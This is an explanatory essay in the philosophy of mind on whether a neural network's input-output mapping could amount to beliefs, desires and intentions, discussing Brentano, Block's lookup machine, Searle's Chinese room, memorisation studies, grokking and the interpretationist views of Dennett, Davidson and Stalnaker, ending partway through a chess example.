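# Can a Neural Network's Input-Output Mapping Amount to Beliefs, Desires and Intentions, and How Human-Like Must It Be?

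## What intentional states are, and what a neural network computes

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at something. Beliefs, desires, fears and intentions are all intentional states. A belief that Paris is crowded, for example, is about Paris. An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs through a very long series of arithmetic operations, whose details come from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some networks, the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce text that reads as though beliefs and plans lay behind it. Researchers disagree sharply about whether any do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about meaning, representation and belief.

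### Brentano's puzzle

The modern use of the term "intentionality" goes back to the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, who revived a medieval idea in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* of 1874. Brentano held that every mental state has an object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we desire, we desire something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* interprets him as claiming that mental states are directed at things other than themselves, that these things have a peculiar status, and that all mental states and only mental states have intentionality.

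This peculiar status causes a problem. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them have to exist, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who never existed. In an appendix of 1911, Brentano granted that only the thinker has to exist, and he wondered whether thinking of something is really a relation or just resembles one. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of someone who wants a two-ton diamond, even though such a diamond may never exist. The person wants a diamond rather than the idea of one, since they already have the idea and still want a diamond. Likewise, people who believed in Poseidon believed in a god, and not just in the idea of Poseidon, which even an atheist can agree exists.

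Dennett and Haugeland describe two more ways in which aboutness differs from an ordinary relation such as sitting next to someone. First, a belief about a frog cannot become a belief about a house and remain the same belief, whereas a person who changes seats is still the same person. Second, aboutness depends on how the object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, then whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

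### Two words that sound similar

To intend something, in the everyday sense, is to be committed to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to finish an article by the end of the month, typing with the intention of writing a first sentence, and typing intentionally. Commitment separates intention from desire, since someone can want very much to leave a job without having decided to. Intentions have intentionality, which means they are about things. Beliefs and fears have it too, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, stresses that intentions have no special place among these states. A system might therefore have beliefs, or something close to them, without intending anything.

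"Intensional", with an s, is a term of logic that applies to sentences. A position in a sentence is intensional if replacing the expression there with another that picks out the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, but "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" can be true while "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false, if Ava does not know that both names refer to that planet. Speaks gives counterexamples in both directions to using this as a test for intentionality, as some philosophers hoped to do. "The thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" describes aboutness, but it stays true under any other name for the river. All animals with hearts have kidneys and vice versa, but "mammals can have heart failure because they have hearts" is true and the same sentence with "kidneys" in place of "hearts" is false,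 although neither sentence describes anyone's mind.

### Attitudes and their contents

Most of the states at issue are propositional attitudes, which are attitudes to a claim that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. Ahmed might hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else fears or believes that it does. The proposition is the content of the state. Intention fits this form less well than belief, because "I intend to go home" names an action and sounds strained when rephrased with a "that" clause.

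Attitudes also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas a desire is satisfied only if the world comes to match it. In daily life, people use beliefs and desires together to predict what others will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows this will predict that Jay will stay home.

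Because attitude and content can vary independently, Speaks asks separately what makes an internal state a belief, rather than a wish or a supposition, and what gives it the content that grass is green. If a researcher finds a pattern of numbers inside a network that correlates with grass being green, this bears on the content but does not yet show that the network believes anything.

### Original and derived intentionality

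Brentano claimed that only mental states have intentionality, or aboutness. Sentences, maps and fuel gauges seem to be counterexamples, since they are about things too. The usual defence is that they have only derived intentionality, which means they get their aboutness from something else. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about Napoleon use them to communicate. Original intentionality would be aboutness that a thing doesn't get from anything else.

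Dennett and Haugeland describe a line of thought that applies this point to machines, without accepting it, and they remark that it "is not really an argument". An encyclopedia has derived intentionality. If someone loads it into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might take the computer for a person. On this view, though, the computer is still a tool, and its answers get whatever meaning they have from the people who built it and use it.

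Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a vending machine built to accept US quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a certain physical state, which we might interpret as "US quarter here now". Some metal slugs produce the same state, and those cases are errors only because the makers and owners want quarters. The machine then goes to Panama, where the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same weight and size, circulated for some years. If its new owner chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the same physical state now signals a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter produces a false reading.

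Nearly everyone accepts that only facts about function and use can settle what a vending machine's states mean. Dennett says the same about human mental states. Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske, among others, hold that there is always a further fact about what a person means, whether or not an interpreter could discover it. If they are right, people have underived intentionality, which a machine with only derived intentionality lacks. Dennett denies that any such property exists.

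The sentences that a language model prints have at least derived intentionality, since they are in a human language. Its internal states are a harder case than either the encyclopedia or the vending machine. An engineer chose the coin detector's state to stand for a quarter, but nobody chose what most of the numbers inside a trained network should stand for, and hardly anyone reads them. If those numbers are about anything, it isn't in any straightforward way because makers or users intended them to be.

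### How a language model produces text

A language model works on numbers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage, the vector for "it" is the same in every sentence.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them. In the dominant design, the transformer, the main operation is attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant the other tokens are (only the earlier ones, in models that generate text) and mixes information from them into the token's vector in those proportions. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets information from "class" flow into the vector for "it". Several attention operations run side by side in every layer, and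 some specialise, for instance in matching verbs to their subjects. Each layer also contains simple units, called neurons by a loose analogy with the brain. Each one multiplies each input by a certain number, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum.

After the last layer the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

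P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T, the "temperature", is a setting that the user or operator picks. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first would have a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. A program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so a full reply takes many passes.

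A neural network's weights are multipliers that are set by training and, in ordinary use, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they change with every input. Philosophers draw a roughly parallel distinction between a standing belief, which a person has even when asleep, and a belief that is at work in the person's current thinking. If a language model has anything like a standing belief about Paris, it is presumably stored in the weights and would show up in the activations when the model uses it.

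Training starts from weights that produce gibberish. In pretraining, developers run the network on text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked turns it into an assistant. Developers then train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

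Millière and Buckner argue that one has to examine a trained language model to find out whether it reasons or believes. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can do neither because it only predicts the next token. The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does, and later training optimises for things other than prediction. Millière and Buckner do not conclude from this that language models reason or believe.

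### The mapping and the process

An input-output mapping pairs every possible input with an output but doesn't specify how to compute the output. The vision scientist David Marr explained the difference between a mapping and a procedure in *Vision* (1982), using the example of a supermarket cash register, which adds numbers. Addition maps the pair (3, 4) to 7 whatever the procedure, and whether the numbers are in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. Even with a single notation, there are usually several possible procedures.

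Two programs can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One stores the answers for all 10,000 ordered pairs in a table. Given 47 and 38, it prints the number in row 47, column 38, which is 85. The other adds digit by digit, as children learn to do. It looks up 7 + 8 in a small table of one-digit sums, gets 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Then it looks up 4 + 3, adds the carried 1, and writes 8. The programs print the same answer for every pair, so their input-output mappings are identical and no quiz on sums in this range could tell them apart.

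The internal differences between the two programs show up when someone alters them. Changing one cell of the large table makes one answer out of 10,000 wrong. Changing the entry for 7 + 8 in the small table from 15 to 14 makes 199 answers wrong, because the program uses that entry for every sum with 7 over 8 in the units or tens column. The digit-wise program can also handle three-digit numbers with hardly any change, whereas the large table would need 990,000 new entries. These facts concern what *would* happen if the programs were altered, and the original mapping does not contain them.

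Behaviour can still be evidence about process if the candidate processes make different errors on some inputs. Marr reports that he and Tomaso Poggio had two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, both based on the same theory of what the brain has to compute. Experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the first algorithm, and favoured something close to the second.

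A language model with fixed weights maps a sequence of tokens to a probability for each possible next token, and chance enters only when the program draws a token. This mapping is too large to write out as a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. Language models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point to evidence that their capacity for memorising is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model solve some problems that it cannot solve in a single pass, so a description of how it reached an answer may have to include those steps as well as its activations.

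### Four levels of likeness

A machine can resemble a person more or less deeply. Take a child who adds 47 and 38 on paper, from right to left, and compare some machines with the child:

1. Same behaviour. The machine gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The program with 10,000 stored answers does this for numbers up to 99.
2. Same broad causal organisation. The machine's internal states also affect one another, and the output, in roughly the way the person's do. An ordinary computer adds in binary. Like the child it can work place by place and pass a carry along, though its digits are only 0 and 1.
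3. Same algorithms and formats. The machine follows the same steps on the same kind of representation. Marr's cash register uses decimal digits and carrying, and he notes that a child may be using the very same algorithm.
4. Same material. The machine consists of living nerve cells, or of something physically very close to them. No cash register qualifies.

Marr distinguished three levels: what a device computes, the representation and algorithm it uses, and its hardware. He held that the choice at one level only loosely constrains the choice at another. Broad causal organisation falls between the first two levels. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. It can require more than the right answers without requiring the same algorithm, so broad causal organisation needs its own level.

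An objection to machine minds may apply at one level and not another. Marr argued that working in parallel, as brains do, and working one step at a time, as computers are said to, differ only in algorithm. He reasoned that anything programmed in parallel can be rewritten to run serially, so the difference is no reason to think that a computer could not perform the same tasks as a brain. It would matter only to someone who thinks that having a mind requires the same algorithm. Likeness at any level also comes in degrees and can vary with the task. Likeness at one level does not guarantee likeness at another, since the brain of someone in a coma is made of the right material but produces almost none of the behaviour.

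Two systems can have the same input-output mapping but work differently inside. If a network paired inputs with outputs exactly as a person with beliefs, desires and intentions would, would it have them too, however it worked inside? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. The table of sums, however, suggests that the mapping is not enough, and so do two other examples. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Ned Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies.

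If the mapping is not enough, we must still ask at what level a machine has to be like a person. Rejecting the lookup table does not answer this. Block objects that his lookup-table machine processes information unintelligently, but he expressly denies that a machine must process information as people do. Someone who agrees with him on both points can allow that a network has beliefs even if its algorithms are entirely unlike a person's. But anyone who ties belief to nerve tissue will deny that a network running on silicon has beliefs, however closely its algorithms match a person's.

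## Thought experiments about machines that give the right answers

Ned Block designed his conversation machine as a counterexample to one definition of intelligence. He developed that definition in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), starting from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. If intelligence were just passing the test, it would depend on the judge. A strict judge might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style, while a gullible one might accept ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words and returns stock phrases, so any remark containing "father" may get a question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to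 leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

Block therefore drops the judge and assumes for the sake of argument that a "sensible" reply can be defined without using mental terms. He also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because a paralysed person, or a clever person playing dumb, has the capacity without the disposition. Under the resulting definition, a system has conversational intelligence if and only if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

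This is a behaviourist definition, since it refers only to what a system can do. Block thinks it survives the objections that defeat behaviourist definitions of belief and desire. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if she believes it is ice cream and not, say, axle grease, so the desire alone does not determine what she does. A good actor can show all the signs of pain without being in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

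### The machine and what Block concludes from it

English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Imagine that a huge team with a huge grant lists every such conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list and works like this:

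1. The interrogator types sentence A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
2. The interrogator types sentence C. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.
3. The machine goes on in the same way until the hour is up.

The machine has the capacity that the definition requires, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He therefore rejects the definition in favour of what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one of them is intelligent.

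Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. If a robot's senses have finite resolution, as a film camera does, then it can receive only finitely many sequences of input in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a response to each. He adds in a note that the conversation machine has no mental states, which would mean that it has no beliefs or desires.

Psychologism rules out one way of producing behaviour but does not require any particular alternative. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, as if a different team of engineers had designed them. One design might draw inferences directly from English sentences, for example, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be "crude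 human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent.

### Objections to Block's argument

Block says that the lookup machine displays only the intelligence of its programmers, but he doesn't think this is true of every programmed machine. If engineers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not the parents. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. So he judges the machine unintelligent because its processing is so simple, and the programmers' role only explains why its replies look clever.

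Another objection is that the dispute is verbal, because Block has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning that includes how the behavior is produced internally. Block replies with a story about Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. When we find this out, we stop taking his play as a sign of genius, but we don't change what we mean by "intelligent", because the ordinary concept already allows that good performance can mislead.

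Block says the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, but he admits he cannot say much about what this richness is. He can still refute a definition of intelligence without explaining it, just as a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if nobody had a better one. But the missing account of richness is a serious gap for anyone trying to classify a real network.

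The machine is also physically impossible, or very nearly. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a logically possible counterexample is still enough, because a definition has to hold in every possible case.

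Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion in the number of cases. Block points out that this already concedes psychologism, since it puts a condition on the internal process. He also doubts the amendment would work. A computer might imitate a person by calculating how every particle in the person's body moves, and it could keep going for a year with the same equations. Block thinks such a computer would arguably not be thinking, but he says he has only sketched the case for this.

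Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) accepts that the lookup machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this and that its internal processes are irrelevant. On his view, the example even supports a version of behaviourism, and, as Wittgenstein held, there might be chaos inside as far as psychology is concerned. This argument requires some difference between what the machine says or would say and what an intelligent speaker would. Block designed the machine so that there would be no such difference within the time limit. The machine runs out of replies after the limit, but Block had already answered that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. A critic could reply that people stop for reasons unrelated to language, such as death. Block agrees that an idealised person could go on forever, but argues that nobody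 can describe this idealisation without distinguishing a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, which a behaviourist is not entitled to do.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) attacked a much larger class of machines, using as his example programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story.

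Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that people outside call the incoming symbols "stories" and "questions" and his own symbols "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, for comparison. He understands those, but not a word of the Chinese. The argument runs roughly as follows:

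1. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese, by matching symbols according to their shapes.
2. That person would still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing, as far as the program goes, that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding Chinese, or for any other intentional state.

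The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Searle's original argument is about understanding and does not directly support conclusions about intentionality in general. Someone could accept that a robot understands no human language and still hold that it has beliefs and desires like a dog's.

Searle had presented the example to several groups of AI researchers, and he reports their replies along with his answers.

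According to the **systems reply**, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also rejects the claim that a subsystem in the man understands Chinese. He objects that the only reason to think so is that the right answers come out, and whether this is enough is the point in dispute. By the same standard, he says, his stomach might understand things, since one can also describe it as processing information.

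Searle's answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. But a part of a person can have a property that the person lacks. For example, a person's liver may weigh a kilogram and a half, but the person doesn't. The philosopher David Cole attacks the intuition behind the original room. He imagines that his neurons are each conscious and that they find it implausible that together they could produce a mind that understands English. They would be wrong, and even if they all thought in Chinese, he would still be an English speaker. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't settle whether the system understands it, though neither argument proves that it does.

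According to the robot reply, a computer would have genuine understanding if it were inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could perceive and act. Searle remarks that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states, again taking the ignorance of the man inside as evidence about the whole machine.

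**The brain simulator reply.** Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining that the man operates a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and that the answers come out after he has turned the right taps. He says that neither the man, nor the pipes, nor the two together understand Chinese. The simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the causal powers that, in his view, let brains produce intentional states. If Searle is right, his answer also applies to language models, which resemble a brain much less than the pipes do.

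Searle grants that we would naturally attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he thinks we would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

Block and Searle both reject the Turing test, but Block's objection is narrower. He objects to one kind of processing, in which very simple steps search an enormous memory, and he holds that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Searle argues that a person could follow any formal principles without understanding anything. He says expressly that his point is not that machines with the same inputs and outputs can work on different principles. So the discovery that a network works out its answers by an elaborate general method should count in its favour for Block but not for Searle, since the method is still a program. Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards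 people as machines, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have intentional states.

### Are real networks lookup tables?

Block's objection applies to a language model only if the model works something like his machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different strings of 100 tokens, about a paragraph of English, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁷⁰

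Nearly all of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible input strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ were something a person might type, that would leave 10⁷⁰. No network can have a separate entry for each, since even a trillion weights is only 10¹².

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can store. They trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so anything a network retains about them must be memorised. The amount memorised rose with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

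If the same rate held for a model with 8 billion weights, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed nearly that much. The rate varies, however. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a similar method on small transformers with a different task and training set-up, and got 0.785 bits per weight.

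When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until they reached their capacity. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they completed it word for word. Models trained on enough text completed passages from their training data hardly more often than new ones. A correct completion is therefore weak evidence that a model memorised the passage, because a model can also complete text it has never seen, just as it can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

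So language models are not literally lookup machines, but they might partly resemble them. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He thought it might do as well in a long test as most people, because people misread, get bored and ramble. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who says that language models interpolate. On this view, they succeed on inputs that are similar enough to their training examples but don't generalise reliably beyond them. The sceptic can point to cases where a superficial change in a task's wording makes a model's performance collapse.

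How much memorising counts against a system having mental states depends on what those states require. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein observe that a system that memorises can represent the world if representing it only means carrying information about it. Memorising is a problem if representation also requires robust models of the world or reasoning of a familiar human kind. They reply that networks do more than memorise, and one of their main examples is a study of a network that learned to add.

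### A network that memorised first and then learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which subtracts 113 from any sum of 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

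They then worked out from the weights and activations that the trained network finds its answers by turning numbers into rotations. In the simplest version of the method, each step around the clock is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, a full circle plus 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13.

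The network cannot turn a dial, but it can compute sines and cosines of the angles, and school trigonometry gives a way to combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for one step. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every candidate answer c by how closely it matches the combined rotation:

score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

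The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With steps of 3.19 degrees, though, an adjacent wrong answer would score 0.998. The network separates the two more clearly by using five step sizes at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2, because the cosines reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

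This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. As a further check, the researchers removed each of the five frequencies from the computation in turn, and each removal made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except those five made it perform slightly better.

The network did not start out with this method. Training ran for thousands of epochs, each a full pass through the training pairs, and fell into three phases:

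| Epochs | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Rises quickly to 100% | Low | Memorises answers and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays near 100% | Low | Builds up the rotation method |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays near 100% | Jumps to nearly 100% | Loses the memorised answers |

Researchers call this late jump "grokking". The network seems from its accuracy curves to make no progress for 8,000 epochs and then improve suddenly. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies at various stages of training and checked the answers on the training pairs. The deletion did more and more harm during the middle phase, so the network was coming to rely on rotation for sums it had already memorised. They attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards zero during training. The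 rotation method works with smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so training favours it and eventually removes the memorised answers. The jump did not occur without weight decay or something similar.

Someone who tested the network only on its training pairs would have seen the same right answers at epoch 1,400 and at epoch 14,000. Testing it on unseen pairs shows whether it has memorised answers or learned to add, but doesn't fully show how it adds. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found transformers solve this problem with one of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza".

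*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to principled understanding. "Understanding" is a generous word for a network that handles one kind of sum with one modulus. Nanda and colleagues' study does show that training on examples can turn something like a lookup table into a general method that nobody programmed, but it doesn't show that language models do this in conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein call Nanda's network an LLM, but it was a tiny transformer that was never trained on sentences. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. In late 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have applied this kind of measurement most completely.

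Networks also do not always memorise first. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes, mainly on modular division. Some of the smaller ones learned the general method straight away, even though they had room to memorise all the training examples, so spare capacity does not by itself make a network a lookup table. Larger ones memorised first, apparently because they memorise faster.

### What intuitions about impossible machines can establish

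Block's machine can be a counterexample to a definition of intelligence even though nobody could build it. If intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly, then an unintelligent machine with that capacity must be inconceivable, and Block appears to have conceived of one. His example is much weaker evidence against the claim that any machine we could build would have to be intelligent to converse that well. No real device could store the whole table of replies, so one that keeps replying sensibly to new questions must use a process that needs less storage. This counts in favour of the claim, although the process might still be a collection of tricks rather than intelligence.

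The argument also depends on people sharing the intuition that the machine has no intelligence, and such intuitions can change with how someone tells the story. Block had earlier imagined a robot whose "brain" is an army of people passing signals, and thought it obvious that the robot had no mind. William Lycan replied by asking the reader to imagine being the size of a molecule inside a human brain. The reader would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it just as absurd that a mind was present. Block grants that intuitions about such creatures are "too easily manipulable to stand on their own", so he looks for the source of each one. He traces the intuition about the lookup machine to the extreme simplicity of its processing. The Chinese room is harder to defend this way, because its program can be as complicated as one likes and the intuition seems to come from imagining oneself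 as the man in the room.

Block is also unsure what he would say if people turned out to work by looking up stored replies. On one theory of how words get their reference, "intelligence" applies to whatever process goes on in people, so he would then have to admit that his machine was intelligent. He is confident that people don't work that way, and he cites experimental psychology as evidence. Applying his verdict to a language model would require comparable evidence about how the model works.

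## Theories on which behaviour settles the question

Block thought his lookup machine showed that behaviour is never enough for intelligence. Interpretationists hold nearly the opposite view about beliefs and desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the thesis that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. If that hypothesis explains a chatbot's behaviour well, an interpretationist sees no further question about whether the chatbot really believes anything.

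Older behaviourist definitions failed because a desire alone does not determine what someone does. Interpretationists therefore ascribe beliefs and desires together and compare the combination with what the system does.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its design is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. As Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes it, this involves roughly three steps:

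1. Work out what the system ought to believe, given its history and what it can perceive.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs.
3. Predict that it will do whatever is rational for something with those beliefs and desires.

If a dehydrated animal has a pool in front of it, we can predict that it will go to the pool, unless it believes that a predator is waiting there. We can't predict how fast it will go or by which route.

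Dennett adds a principle of parsimony. We should take the intentional stance only if it gives us predictive power that we couldn't feasibly get from the other stances, and we shouldn't ascribe more specific beliefs than we need to make the predictions. But if the stance reliably yields many predictions, Dennett considers the system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", even if its beliefs don't each correspond to something inside it.

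Dennett thinks the intentional stance picks out real patterns, so beliefs don't depend only on how an observer sees things. As Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *What's it like to be a chat?*, he holds that data contain a pattern if and only if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them bit by bit. One example is the glider in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who spots one on an otherwise empty grid can predict that it will be 100 squares further on after 400 steps, without calculating what each cell does. The glider consists only of cells, but someone who didn't notice it would miss something about the grid. Dennett thinks the same is true of beliefs and the physical events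 in a brain.

### Davidson's radical interpretation

Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking how anyone could learn to understand an unknown language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he imagines an interpreter who has no dictionary but can tell which sentences people hold true, and in what circumstances. If Kurt and other speakers hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near them, this is evidence that the sentence means that it is raining.

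Kurt's attitude to the sentence depends both on what it means and on what he believes. If he holds it true on a dry day, he may have a false belief about the weather, or the sentence may mean something else. So the interpreter has to assume that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, which Davidson calls the principle of charity. Davidson thinks the interpreter has no choice about this, because error makes sense only against a background of widespread success. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, point out that this makes it impossible to have some beliefs without having many others.

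According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Davidson and Dennett agree that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving, in words and otherwise, in ways that are rational given those beliefs and desires. Davidson's version is stricter, because he argued that only creatures with a language have beliefs. He also held that an interpreter works out what people believe partly by comparing what they say with what is happening around them. Someone who only exchanges typed messages with a chatbot can do little of that.

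### Stalnaker's definition and a game of chess

Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), defines belief and desire together, roughly as follows:

- Someone desires that P if they are disposed to do things that would usually make P true, supposing their beliefs were correct.
- Someone believes that P if they are disposed to do things that would usually get them what they want, supposing P and the rest of their beliefs were correct.

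Suppose a chatbot is playing White in a chess game by typing its moves. Its queen can capture the pawn on f7, next to Black's king, and the capture is checkmate because a white bishop on c4 protects the queen. The chatbot makes the capture. This move fits a chatbot that wants to win and believes the bishop is on c4. But it equally fits a chatbot that wants to lose and believes the bishop is gone, because without the bishop Black's king could take the queen.

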